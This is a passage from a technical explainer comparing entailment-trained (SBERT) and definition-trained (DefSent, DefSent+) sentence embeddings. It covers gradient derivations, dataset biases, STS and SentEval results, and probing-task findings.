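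The pull and push come from $|u - v|$. Reimers and Gurevych tested how much it matters by training SBERT with different classifier inputs and measuring Spearman's correlation, times 100, on the development set of an STS benchmark. The correlation was 66.0 with only $u$ and $v$ as inputs and 80.8 with $|u - v|$ added. It was low without the difference because each label's score was then one number from the premise plus another from the hypothesis, so the classifier couldn't detect whether the two sentences matched.

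Reimers and Gurevych call $|u - v|$ the most important component, but by itself it scored only 69.8, so $u$ and $v$ must contribute something too. One candidate is the direction of entailment. "The dog sleeps" doesn't entail "A puppy naps", since the dog may be old, but $|u - v|$ is the same in both orders. Swapping the two sentences changes the scores by

$$(W_u - W_v)(u - v),$$

up to sign. To get both orders right, the encoder therefore has to separate specific sentences from general ones along directions that a linear classifier can read.

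### From a fixed word vector to a frozen prediction layer

The idea behind definition training is that a definition and the word it defines mean the same thing, so their vectors should match. Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, trained encoders on about 900,000 definitions of 100,000 words, taken from five dictionaries and the opening paragraphs of Simple Wikipedia articles. The target was the defined word's vector from Word2Vec, a program that learns word vectors from running text, and this vector stayed fixed. One loss was simply the cosine distance between the definition's vector $u$ and the target $t$. The other also used the vector $r$ of a random word:

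$$\max(0,\; m - \cos(u, t) + \cos(u, r)), \qquad m = 0.1.$$

This loss reaches zero once the definition is closer to its own word than to the random word by a margin of 0.1. (The paper prints a minus sign before the last cosine, which must be a misprint, because the loss would then fall as $u$ approached the random word.)

Hill and colleagues compared a recurrent encoder with one that adds up word vectors and so ignores word order. They tested both on 500 definitions of words absent from training, ranking all candidate words by closeness to the encoder's output. The correct word had a median rank of 19 with the best recurrent version and 14 with the best additive one. Naming a word from its definition seems to require very little information about word order.

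*DefSent* (Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda, 2021) replaced the recurrent encoder with BERT or a similar model and trained it using the model's own word-prediction layer. In pretraining, this layer predicts a hidden word from the contextual vector at its position. DefSent instead gives the layer the pooled vector of a whole definition, and training raises the probability of the defined word. The layer stays frozen, so there is no new classifier and only the encoder changes. Tsukagoshi and colleagues expected a definition's vector to end up near the vector BERT would compute for the defined word used in the same sense.

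### How a definition moves the vector

If the prediction layer were purely linear, with one output vector $e_j$ per vocabulary word as the rows of a matrix $E$, the probabilities and the loss for a defined word $w$ would be

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(E u + b), \qquad L = -\log p_w.$$

The derivative with respect to the scores is again $p - y$, and the gradient at $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = E^\top (p - y) = \sum_j p_j e_j - e_w.$$

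The gradient of the loss with respect to $u$ is the average of all output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities, minus the output vector of the correct word. Training therefore moves $u$ towards the correct word's vector and away from the weighted average.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with output vectors (2, 1) for "dog", (1, 2) for "cat" and (−1, 1) for "car", and $b$ is zero. The encoder maps "a domestic animal that barks" to $u$ = (1, 1). The scores are 3, 3 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The probability-weighted average of the output vectors is (1.44, 1.49), and subtracting the vector for "dog" gives a gradient of (−0.56, 0.49). Subtracting half the gradient from $u$ gives (1.28, 0.76) and raises the probability of "dog" from 0.49 to 0.62. Because "car" had almost no probability, the step comes almost entirely from the difference between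 "dog" and "cat". Training with this loss therefore mostly teaches the encoder to separate a word from its closest competitors.

BERT's real prediction layer is more complicated, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, set out. Before comparing the vector with the output vectors, it applies a matrix $A$ with a bias $a$, a non-linear function called GELU, and a normalisation step LN:

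$$h = \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{GELU}(A u + a)), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(E h + b).$$

The formula "weighted average minus target" therefore gives the gradient at $h$. The gradient at $u$ is this gradient multiplied by the transposed matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to $u$, which can rotate and stretch it. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the biases in this layer raise the probability of frequent words. DefSent freezes the layer, so when the defined word is rare, the definition's vector has to offset a bias toward common words that BERT learned from ordinary text.

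### Does the encoder learn to name words?

Tsukagoshi and colleagues tested DefSent on 6,930 definitions of 979 words that had not been targets in training. Without fine-tuning, BERT-base with mean pooling ranked the correct word first for 0.01% of the definitions. DefSent training raised this to 19.7%, or 20.8% when the vector came from the marker at the start of the input. In both cases, the correct word was in the top ten for about 54% of the definitions. The best model, RoBERTa-large (RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with more pretraining), ranked the correct word first for 27.0%.

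The prediction layer had only processed vectors from single positions, not averages over whole sentences. The near-zero starting point therefore doesn't mean that the information was missing, just as a failed probe wouldn't. Training mostly had to move the information to where this layer could use it.

Freezing the layer probably also helps with new words, since every word in the vocabulary already has a usable output vector. If training could change these vectors, the vector of a word that was never a target would only move away from the definitions.

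Many of the wrong answers are close in meaning to the right one. For "a person who is in charge", DefSent on BERT-large ranked "leader", "boss" and "master" highest, while the dictionary's word was "chief". This answer scores zero on top-1 accuracy, so that metric understates how much of the meaning the vector contains.

### How many directions can the error take?

The three entries of $p - y$ always add up to zero, because the probabilities and the correct values both add up to 1. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the rows of $W_u + W_d S$, the entailment gradient can therefore be written as

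$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (p_1 - y_1)(a_1 - a_3) + (p_2 - y_2)(a_2 - a_3).$$

For a given classifier and a given pattern of signs in $S$, every possible error is a mixture of two fixed directions. In the definition task, the same argument gives one fewer direction than there are words. BERT's default vocabulary in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* has 30,522 words and word pieces, which would give 30,521 directions, but at most 768 can be independent because $u$ has only 768 entries.

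Researchers disagree about whether this second limit does harm. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that in several language models, 95% to 99% of the size of the error at the word scores fails to reach the vector below, and they argue that this makes training much less efficient. Murugan (2026) replies in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* that the missing part isn't wasted, because it still trains the output layer. In DefSent, the missing part has no effect because the output layer is frozen.

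Entailment training can store more than two numbers in a vector, because the signs in $S$ differ from pair to pair and each pattern of signs gives different directions. In the puppy example, the gradient was (0.79, −0.79). If $v$ were at (2, 0), the absolute difference would still be (1, 1), but the gradient would be (0.79, 0.79). The classifier's weights also change during training.

The encoder's weights matter more, because all sentences share them. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the vector for sentence $x$ with respect to the encoder's weights, $g$ the gradient at that vector, and $\eta$ the step size. With plain gradient descent, one training step on $x$ changes the vector of another sentence $x'$ by approximately

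$$\Delta u' \approx -\eta \, J(x') \, J(x)^\top g.$$

In a deep network, the product of the two $J$ matrices can change the direction of $g$ considerably. An encoder may also need many intermediate features to get even a three-way choice right, and some of these can remain readable in $u$. Information from pretraining also stays in the vector unless training disturbs it.

Murugan's experiments offer some indirect support. In a small language model with 32-dimensional vectors, Murugan removed all but four directions from the error that entered the network, leaving the predictions and the output layer's own training as they were. The final loss rose from 2.25 to 2.45, where guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes would give 5.55. So the model still learned most of what it otherwise would have. (This was next-byte prediction with a tiny model, not sentence encoding, so it shows only that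 a narrow error channel is compatible with learning a lot.)

### What the training data reward

*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), a study of InferSent, argues that an encoder that can represent some structure won't necessarily learn to, because what it learns depends largely on the training data.

SNLI, the source of more than half of SBERT's pairs, began with photo captions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, describe how about 2,500 crowd workers each saw captions without the photos and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions give these examples:

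- "There are animals outdoors." (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." (contradiction)

To label these, a network needs to connect dogs with animals and a field with the outdoors, and to detect that running excludes sitting. None of the labels would change if the caption had "meadow" instead of "field".

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, note that reasoning about time, belief and possibility is too rare in SNLI, which is built from captions, to affect performance. They built MultiNLI, which SBERT was also trained on, from ten kinds of speech and writing, five of which appear in the training data. The version of InferSent described above was trained only on SNLI, so its training did less than SBERT's to encourage encoding information about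 time.

The labels also correlate with properties that have little to do with meaning. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, so an encoder can lower its loss by encoding sentence length. In 8.8% of entailment pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

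DefSent's definitions come from the Oxford Dictionary. The frozen layer can only predict words in BERT's vocabulary, which cuts the training set from 29,413 words to 7,732. These words have 54,142 definitions, about seven per word, with an average length of 9.5 words. All of a word's definitions have the same target even when they describe different senses, so the loss does not reward the encoder for keeping those senses apart.

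| | SBERT | DefSent |
|---|---|---|
| Training input | Pair of sentences | One definition |
| Possible answers | 3 labels | About 30,000 words |
| Output layer | New, trained with the encoder | Pretrained, frozen |
| Training examples | 942,854 pairs | 54,142 definitions |
| Weight updates in one pass (16 examples each) | About 59,000 | About 3,400 |
| Training time with BERT-base | About 120 minutes | About 10 minutes |

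The training times are from the 2022 comparison by Tsukagoshi and colleagues, who used the same type of graphics card for both.

### Three predictions

Definition training should preserve more information about which words a sentence contains than entailment training does. Choosing the defined word from thousands of candidates needs finer lexical information than choosing among three entailment labels. An entailment label often stays the same when a synonym replaces a word. One MultiNLI pair has "received a third transmission" in the premise and "got a third transmission" in the hypothesis, and the label is entailment.

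The argument isn't conclusive, because a definition rarely contains the word it defines. When the prediction layer gives probability to the definition's own words, the loss pushes $u$ away from them. But these words are often close in meaning to the target, so moving $u$ towards the target also brings it near them. DefSent's output is consistent with this. For "very strange; bizarre", it ranked the correct word, "weird", first, followed by the definition's two content words, "strange" and "bizarre". For "the general activity of selling", it ranked "selling" above the correct answer, "sale".

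Entailment training should be somewhat better than definition training at separating sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. Only entailment training compares sentences, and Tsukagoshi and colleagues expected it to have this advantage because NLI data contain many pairs with similar wording. Figures from Williams and colleagues seem to weaken this argument. In both SNLI and MultiNLI, only about 30% of pairs share more than 37% of their tokens, and hypotheses that add, replace or move a single word of the premise make up just 1.6% of SNLI and 1.2% of MultiNLI. Definitions can also teach one-word distinctions, since "an adult male horse" and "an adult female horse" have different target words. DefSent on BERT-large predicted "king" for "royal man" and "queen" for "royal woman".

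DefSent should also stay closer than SBERT to the pretrained model. Its frozen output layer ties the vectors to a space that BERT already used, and it makes about one-seventeenth as many weight updates as SBERT. In the original set-ups with BERT-base and mean pooling, its learning rate was also lower, at about 0.000011 against SBERT's 0.00002. The best test is on properties that neither task seems to need much, such as whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. If DefSent retains more of such a property than SBERT does, it probably comes from BERT's pretraining.

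Such a result would still not establish the cause. DefSent may stay close to BERT because it trains on definitions, or because it trains for a much shorter time. Training SBERT on only 54,142 pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the 2022 comparison used the full datasets.

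## How do entailment-trained and definition-trained embeddings differ?

SBERT and DefSent perform about equally well on average but have different strengths. In a 2022 comparison, Tsukagoshi and colleagues found that SBERT did better on sentiment and on sentences that share most of their words, while DefSent kept more information about which words a sentence contains. Both matched human similarity ratings far better than plain BERT. But plain BERT had the best average score on the ten probing tasks, so fine-tuning seems to have made some properties harder to recover from the embeddings.

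### What stayed the same and what changed

Tsukagoshi and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models (BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large) on entailment pairs and, separately, on dictionary definitions. Every run used mean pooling, batches of 16 examples and one pass over the data. For each combination of model and training data, they tried six learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.00005 and kept the one with the best validation score. They also tested each model without fine-tuning. They averaged similarity scores over ten training runs with different random seeds, and classification scores over three.

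In 2021, Tsukagoshi and colleagues reported how much DefSent's scores vary between random seeds. For BERT-base with mean pooling, the standard deviation was 0.21 points on the STS average and 0.31 on question classification, so a two-point gap is unlikely to come from the seeds alone. RoBERTa-large varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.73 on the STS average.

The design keeps pretraining, architecture and pooling fixed, but not the amount of training or the output layer.

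### Similarity depends on where the sentences come from

With BERT-base, the average Spearman's ρ (times 100) over seven STS datasets was 52.58 without fine-tuning, 73.19 for SBERT and 75.20 for DefSent. Most of DefSent's two-point lead comes from one dataset, STS13, where it scored 81.76 to SBERT's 72.51. On the other six datasets, its average lead was 0.8 points. Half of the 1,500 sentence pairs in STS13 are glosses (short definitions from resources such as WordNet), and DefSent learned from definitions.

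Tsukagoshi and colleagues expected each encoder to do best on text that resembles its training data. To check, they split the STS datasets from 2012 to 2016 into 24 groups by source. DefSent had a noticeable lead on three of the four groups that consist of glosses. SBERT did better on a group of students' answers, whose format resembles NLI data, but also on a group of forum posts and a group of news headlines, where similarity to the training data doesn't obviously explain the result. DefSent beat plain BERT on all 24 groups, while SBERT fell below plain BERT on some.

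The overall ranking also depends on the pretrained model. SBERT scored higher than DefSent on both RoBERTa-base (74.10 to 72.55) and RoBERTa-large (77.99 to 71.41). Pooling may be part of the reason. In the 2021 experiments, DefSent on RoBERTa-base scored 75.62 using the vector from the first position but 73.02 with mean pooling. Using mean pooling for every model makes the training signals easier to compare, but it isn't DefSent's best setting. The comparison may also understate SBERT's performance, because the 2022 version on BERT-base scored 1.7 points below the 74.89 that Reimers and Gurevych had published. With the published score, DefSent would have almost no lead on BERT-base.

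### Sentences that share most of their words

Two sentences can share nearly all their words and still mean different things. Tsukagoshi and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct words in the two sentences, the coefficient is

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

"A man is playing a guitar" has five distinct words, since "a" counts once, and "A guy is playing an instrument" has six. They share "a", "is" and "playing", so the coefficient is 2·3/(5 + 6), or 0.545. The coefficient ranges from 0, when two sentences share no words, to 1, when they have the same set of words in any order.

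They sorted all pairs in the STS Benchmark, one of the seven datasets, by this coefficient and split them into five equal groups. Similarity was generally harder to rank in the groups with more overlap. SBERT scored higher than DefSent in those groups and lower in the groups with little overlap.

Tsukagoshi and colleagues predicted this result, but the reason for it is less certain. They attribute SBERT's advantage to the many similar-looking pairs in NLI data, although figures from Williams and colleagues suggest that such pairs are a minority. SBERT's loss also compares two sentences directly, which DefSent's never does, and that alone might explain the advantage.

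Cosines from different encoders are easy to misread because they are on different scales. The average cosine is 0.678 for SBERT, 0.809 for DefSent and 0.816 for plain BERT, and the spread differs too. People rated "A man is playing a guitar" and "A guy is playing an instrument" 3.8 out of 5 for similarity. SBERT gives this pair a cosine of 0.646 and DefSent gives it 0.895, but the difference in averages accounts for about half of that gap, so the higher cosine doesn't by itself show that DefSent is closer to human judgment. Plain BERT gives a cosine of 0.890, almost as high as DefSent's 0.895, to the sentences about the guitarist and the woman cutting vegetables.

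Comparing pairs within one encoder avoids this problem. SBERT wrongly ranks the instrument pair below the pair with "The girl is playing the guitar", which gets 0.747 although people rated it only 2.25. DefSent doesn't make this mistake. The mistake is strange for an encoder trained on entailment. Anyone who plays a guitar plays an instrument, so the first sentence of the instrument pair entails the second, and training on such pairs should pull their vectors together. One possible explanation is that the entailment only runs one way, and separating the specific sentence from the general one could lower their cosine.

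DefSent's worst case among these examples is "A man is playing a guitar and singing". DefSent scores it 0.977, almost the same as "The man is playing the guitar" at 0.978, while people rated the two 3.2 and 4.909. Tsukagoshi and colleagues use this example to illustrate DefSent's trouble with high word overlap. But the five pairs don't illustrate the general pattern very well. Their ranking by Dice coefficient correlates at 0.9 with SBERT's ranking and 0.8 with DefSent's, so SBERT follows word overlap slightly more closely on these sentences. The five-way split of the whole benchmark is much better evidence.

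### Sentiment gets easier to read, question types get harder

On SentEval's downstream tasks, Tsukagoshi and colleagues trained logistic regression on the frozen vectors. These are the accuracies with BERT-base, in per cent:

| Task | No fine-tuning | SBERT | DefSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 81.50 | 82.67 | 81.77 |
| CR (product reviews) | 86.94 | 89.43 | 87.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 85.94 | 88.12 | 86.27 |
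| MPQA (opinion in short phrases) | 87.72 | 89.66 | 89.90 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 73.68 | 76.19 | 75.38 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 95.22 | 93.44 | 94.91 |
| TREC (question type) | 90.60 | 85.93 | 90.07 |
| Average | 85.94 | 86.49 | 86.61 |

The averages are within 0.7 points of each other because SBERT's gains on sentiment and paraphrase largely cancel its losses on SUBJ and TREC. DefSent stays closer to plain BERT on most tasks.

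Results from the other pretrained models show whether this is specific to BERT-base. The next table gives the change, in percentage points, from each model without fine-tuning.

| | SST-2, SBERT | SST-2, DefSent | TREC, SBERT | TREC, DefSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +2.2 | +0.3 | −4.7 | −0.5 |
| BERT-large | +1.5 | +0.2 | −5.9 | −2.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | +2.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 | −0.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

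SBERT scores higher on sentiment with all four models. It scores much lower on question types with three of them, but with the fourth, RoBERTa-large, the two encoders are practically tied.

Reimers and Gurevych had already concluded that SBERT captures sentiment well, because it clearly beat InferSent and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder on sentiment tasks. But InferSent also learned from NLI, so we can learn little from that comparison about what entailment labels contribute. The comparison with plain BERT is more useful. One plausible reason entailment labels would help with sentiment is that a crowd worker who needs a definitely false sentence can write the opposite. The encoder then has to separate words like "happy" and "sad", which occur in similar contexts.

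Wang and Kuo (2020) also found a loss on question types when they ran SentEval separately for *SBERT-WK*. TREC accuracy fell from 91.6% with averaged BERT vectors to 86.4% with SBERT-base, while SST-2 accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.4%. Their own method builds the sentence vector from several layers of the fine-tuned network instead of only the last one, and needs no further training. Its base version scored 93.2% on TREC and 89.2% on SST-2. Entailment training therefore seems mostly to have made information about question type harder to read from the average of the last layer, rather than removing it from the network.

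Tsukagoshi and colleagues argue that TREC and SUBJ depend heavily on individual words, and that SBERT's vectors must therefore contain less information about which words a sentence has. Another possible mechanism is a change in which words count most. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *BERTを用いた文埋め込みモデルの単語の暗黙的な重み付け* ("Implicit word weighting in BERT-based sentence embedding models"), measured how much each word contributes to the vector. They found that the contribution correlates with

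$$-\log P(w),$$

where $P(w)$ is the word's frequency, and that further training for sentence embeddings strengthens this tendency. A word that makes up one in 500 words of ordinary text gets a value of 6.2 with natural logarithms, and one that makes up one in 100,000 gets 11.5. Question words such as "who" and "where" are frequent, so they would lose influence.

Greater weight on rarer words could explain the TREC results, but it fits poorly with the probing results. It should make the mid-frequency words in SentEval's word content task easier to recover, yet SBERT did poorly on that task too.

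### What the probes found

Across the ten probing tasks, plain BERT had the best average accuracy, followed by DefSent and then SBERT. DefSent was about level with plain BERT on word content, tense and subject number, so its losses must lie mainly in the other seven tasks. This agrees with the expectation that definition training preserves more information about words. (It seems to conflict with the 2018 comparison by Conneau and colleagues, in which entailment-trained recurrent encoders did well on word content.)

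Word content is the most direct test here, because a high TREC score may come from many cues. Tense and subject number are less informative, because averaged word vectors already do well on both tasks.

Tsukagoshi and colleagues' conclusion that SBERT encodes semantic information rather than linguistic information, such as which words occur, is a bit too strong. SBERT still classifies 86% of the TREC questions correctly, and its advantage over plain BERT on sentiment is about two points. The two kinds of embeddings emphasize different information, but much of what they encode is the same. "Semantic" is also ambiguous, because SentEval counts tense and subject number as semantic properties, and those are among the tasks where DefSent held up best.

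### Does definition training teach composition?

Tsukagoshi and colleagues also suggest that DefSent is good at composition, or building the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words. They base this on its lead on glosses and on MPQA, which tests classifiers on short phrases.

DefSent led SBERT on MPQA by only 0.24 points with BERT-base, and it had no lead with the other models. The two tied at 90.04 on BERT-large, and SBERT scored higher on RoBERTa-base (90.95 to 90.56) and RoBERTa-large (90.99 to 90.97). Both encoders beat the model without fine-tuning by at least 1.9 points in every case, so either training signal seems to help with phrases.

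In the 2021 paper, Tsukagoshi and colleagues fed phrases that are not definitions into DefSent on BERT-large and looked at which words the prediction layer ranked highest. For "not good" these were "bad", "poor" and "wrong", and for "not bad" they were "okay", "fair" and "good". An encoder that only registered the main topic of a phrase couldn't do this. Other outputs look more like loose association, such as "godzilla" for "Star wars in Japan". These few examples don't show that DefSent composes meanings better than SBERT, which can't be tested the same way because it has no word-prediction layer.

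There is therefore fairly good evidence that NLI training makes sentiment easier to read from the embeddings and that definition training preserves word information. The evidence about composition is weak. SBERT's 0.8-point advantage on paraphrases with BERT-base is also uncertain, because DefSent's score on that task had a standard deviation of 0.78 across seeds in 2021.

### Combining the two signals

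If the signals preserve different information, using both should work better than using one. Tsukagoshi and colleagues tried five combinations. They trained models on NLI and then on definitions, in the reverse order, and on both at once, with 19 NLI steps for each definition step to match the sizes of the datasets. They also trained SBERT and DefSent separately and either averaged the two vectors or joined them end to end. These are the STS averages:

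| | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 73.19 | 74.31 | 74.10 | 77.99 |
| DefSent | 75.20 | 75.16 | 72.55 | 71.41 |
| NLI, then definitions | 78.45 | 79.06 | 79.19 | 76.61 |
| Definitions, then NLI | 72.89 | 75.24 | 74.58 | 78.18 |
| Both at once | 72.89 | 76.69 | 75.44 | 67.62 |
| Averaged vectors | 77.81 | 78.63 | 76.36 | 79.53 |
| Joined vectors | 76.03 | 77.25 | 74.90 | 78.73 |

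Training on NLI and then on definitions worked best for three of the four models, but on RoBERTa-large it scored 76.61, below the 77.99 of SBERT alone. DefSent was unusually weak on that model, so the definition training may have lowered the score.

The order of training matters a lot. Models trained on definitions and then on NLI ended up within one point of SBERT in all four cases, which suggests that the definition stage had little lasting effect. The length of the stages may explain this, since NLI training took about 59,000 weight updates and definition training about 3,400. A short definition stage can adjust what a model learned from NLI, but the much longer NLI stage can overwrite what it learned from definitions. Tsukagoshi and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

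Averaging and joining beat both single encoders on every pretrained model. Write $u_S$ and $u_D$ for the SBERT and DefSent vectors of one sentence, and $v_S$ and $v_D$ for those of the other. The dot product of the joined vectors is

$$u_S \cdot v_S + u_D \cdot v_D.$$

If all four vectors have the same length, the cosine of the joined vectors is the mean of the two encoders' cosines. The guitar and instrument sentences would get (0.646 + 0.895)/2, or 0.77, and the pair with the girl would get 0.79. The joined vectors would still make SBERT's mistake because its cosines vary more than DefSent's and so affect the ranking more.

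With averaged vectors, the dot product is, apart from a constant factor,

$$u_S \cdot v_S + u_D \cdot v_D + u_S \cdot v_D + u_D \cdot v_S.$$

The two extra terms compare SBERT's vector for one sentence with DefSent's vector for the other, so they would be noise if the encoders used unrelated coordinates. Averaging scored higher than joining on all four models, which suggests that the coordinates still partly line up. This makes sense because both encoders started from the same pretrained weights.

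These gains don't prove that the signals are complementary, because averaging two models often helps even if they differ only in their random seeds. All five combinations mix the two signals, so a comparison with the average of two SBERT models, or of two DefSent models, would show how much of the gain comes simply from using two models.

The downstream results for the two sequences are more informative. With BERT-base, adding a definition stage to SBERT raised the TREC score from 85.93 to 89.33 and lowered the SST-2 score from 88.12 to 86.69. Adding an NLI stage to DefSent lowered TREC from 90.07 to 83.33 and raised SST-2 from 86.27 to 88.98. The other three pretrained models showed the same pattern on both tasks in both sequences. Some of the changes are small, particularly on RoBERTa-large, but this is probably the best evidence in the paper that the two training signals change the embeddings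 in different ways.

With BERT-base, SBERT scored 86.49 on the downstream average and DefSent 86.61, while averaging their vectors gave 87.47 and joining them gave 87.93. Joined vectors have an advantage here because they give logistic regression twice as many inputs. *Sentence Embeddings using Definition Sentences* (Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda, 2023), a longer journal article, again reports that the ranking of the methods depends on the task and the data, and that combining them helps.

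### DefSent+ and later work with definitions

DefSent's restriction to BERT's vocabulary rules out phrases, and also words like "jubilant", which BERT splits into pieces. Liu (2024), in *DefSent+*, removed this limit by computing a target vector for each entry from its definitions:

$$e_w = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{enc}(d_j),$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the definitions of entry $w$ and enc is the pooled output of the encoder. The target for "revitalize", for example, is the average of the vectors for "give new life or vigor to" and "imbue something with new life and vitality". The encoder then learns to pick the right entry for a definition through a loss like DefSent's, with these targets in place of BERT's output vectors. The targets stay fixed, while a small layer between the encoder and the targets trains along with the encoder.

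Plain BERT's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so they make poor targets. Liu therefore trained in rounds, using the improved encoder from each round to compute the targets for the next. Each round started from the original pretrained weights. Three rounds worked best for plain BERT and RoBERTa, and a fourth made the embeddings worse. For the BERT models, Liu also transformed the final targets to make their dimensions as statistically independent as possible.

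The columns of this table give STS averages for growing sets of definitions. The first column is the original DefSent with its best pooling.

| | DefSent, about 54,000 | New targets, 67,553 | 122,209 | 331,472 | 331,472, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.11 | 75.36 | 76.61 | 77.88 | 78.65 |
| BERT-large | 75.65 | 77.22 | 78.74 | 79.40 | 80.00 |
| RoBERTa-base | 75.62 | 75.92 | 77.21 | 78.44 | 79.04 |
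| RoBERTa-large | 74.19 | 77.39 | 79.00 | 79.81 | 80.22 |

With mean pooling, the final RoBERTa-large score is 80.22, above SBERT's 77.99. DefSent's poor result on RoBERTa-large thus came from how it used the definitions, not from a general weakness of definitions as a signal. On BERT-base, the new targets alone added very little.

Some of the increase in scores from 67,553 to 122,209 definitions may come from pooling. For most of the larger runs, Liu put each sentence into a template that ends in "means" followed by a hidden word, and used the vector at the hidden position. Liu also chose some settings by their STS scores, so the reported scores are probably a little high.

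Definition training also helped encoders that had already been trained contrastively, such as SimCSE, which learns by matching two slightly different vectors of the same sentence. The best of ten DefSent+ runs raised the score of SimCSE on BERT-base from 76.25 to 79.76. This resembles the gain from adding definition training after NLI training.

More recent language models can name words from descriptions without any definition training. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a prompt with pairs of descriptions and words, then asked it for the word that matches a new description. When the prompt also paired the new description with the wrong word, the model at first tended to repeat that word, but shifted to the right one as the prompt included more correct pairs for other concepts. The study also tested 66 other open models.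 These experiments don't measure sentence embeddings, but they suggest that such models already have much of the ability that DefSent had to train into BERT's pooled vector.

### More data, a frozen layer or shorter training?

SBERT was trained on about 17 times as many examples as DefSent, for about 17 times as many updates, and with a new output layer, whereas DefSent's was frozen. Any of these differences could explain why probes recover less information about words from SBERT's vectors. Existing results weaken all three explanations somewhat but don't rule any of them out.

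The amount of training data can't affect TREC scores in a simple way. DefSent+ used 331,472 definitions, six times as many as DefSent, and with BERT-base it still scored 89.60 on TREC, compared with 89.20 for DefSent in Liu's tests and 85.93 for SBERT in the 2022 comparison. But SBERT had about three times as many examples as DefSent+, so a larger dictionary might still lower the score.

BERT's frozen word-prediction layer isn't necessary for a high TREC score either, because DefSent+ on BERT gets one without it. But DefSent+'s target vectors are also frozen, and in the first round they come from plain BERT. Such fixed targets may be enough to keep the encoder close to its pretrained state.

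The total length of training can't fully explain the difference between SBERT and the definition-trained models. The last DefSent+ round on BERT-base took about 10,400 updates, three times as many as DefSent, with a higher learning rate than the original SBERT used. The models trained on NLI and then on definitions also had more updates than SBERT and still did better on TREC. The length of the NLI stage might still matter, since none of these experiments shows how much word information SBERT has lost after only 3,400 updates.

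Liu's results also make the link between NLI and sentiment less certain. DefSent+ on RoBERTa-base scored 92.20 on SST-2, slightly above SBERT's 92.06, without training on entailment labels. On BERT-base it scored only 86.55, close to DefSent's score. The RoBERTa result used the template, so it's unclear whether the definitions or the pooling helped.

A better experiment would vary these factors separately. It would train the same BERT checkpoint on each signal, using the same pooling, learning rate, and number of examples (54,142). One pass over those examples takes about 3,400 updates, and 17 passes would take nearly as many as SBERT's full training. Adding a run on all 942,854 NLI pairs would separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates. The experiment would also need to test each signal with both a frozen and a trainable output layer. For NLI, researchers could train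 the three-way classifier on plain BERT's vectors, then freeze it before training the encoder.

Researchers could save each encoder at regular intervals and run the word content probe, TREC and SST-2 on it. If SBERT's disadvantage on word content disappears at equal numbers of updates, training length was the main cause. If it disappears only when both output layers are frozen, the output layer was responsible. If it persists in all these conditions, the remaining explanation is the training signal itself (the kind of text, the targets and the loss).

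## What do translation, parsing and reconstruction leave in the vector?

Conneau and colleagues, using ten probing tasks they built for the experiment, found in 2018 that training an encoder to translate makes grammar easier to read from its sentence vectors. Training it to parse has a stronger effect on grammar but leaves few individual words readable. Surprisingly, training it to reconstruct its input leaves almost as few. Their results for NLI are harder to interpret because an untrained encoder sometimes did better and the ranking depended on the type of encoder.

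### Three encoders, eight versions of each

Unlike SBERT and DefSent, the 2018 encoders started from random weights. Only their fastText word vectors were pretrained, and these stayed fixed, so differences between the encoders can't come from better or worse word vectors.

Two of the encoders are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions. One uses its last state as the sentence vector, and the other max-pools the states for all the words. The third, a Gated ConvNet, has eight layers that each combine neighbouring words, and it also uses max pooling. Conneau and colleagues left one version of each encoder untrained and trained the other seven on these tasks:

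- translating about two million English sentences from the European Parliament into French, German or Finnish (three versions);
- reconstructing English sentences from the same source;
- parsing sentences from that source, by writing out each grammatical tree as a string of brackets and tags;
- generating the next sentence, with 30 million sentences from books;
- NLI, with about a million pairs.

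Translation, reconstruction and parsing use the same source text, so comparisons among them mostly show the effect of the training target. Next-sentence and NLI training differ from these three in the kind and amount of text as well as in the target.

In every task except NLI, a decoder receives the sentence vector at each step and nothing else from the encoder. This restriction is severe, as the scores on English-to-French translation show. The max-pooling BiLSTM scored 27.0 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, while a BiLSTM with attention, which gives the decoder a separate vector for each word, scored 39.1.

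### Words, length and grammar

These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the BiLSTM with max pooling:

| Training | Word content | Length | Tree depth | Top constituents | Bigram shift | Object number | Odd man out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.8 | 73.3 | 46.2 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 81.9 | 73.3 |
| NLI | 87.3 | 71.7 | 41.6 | 70.5 | 65.1 | 80.3 | 62.1 |
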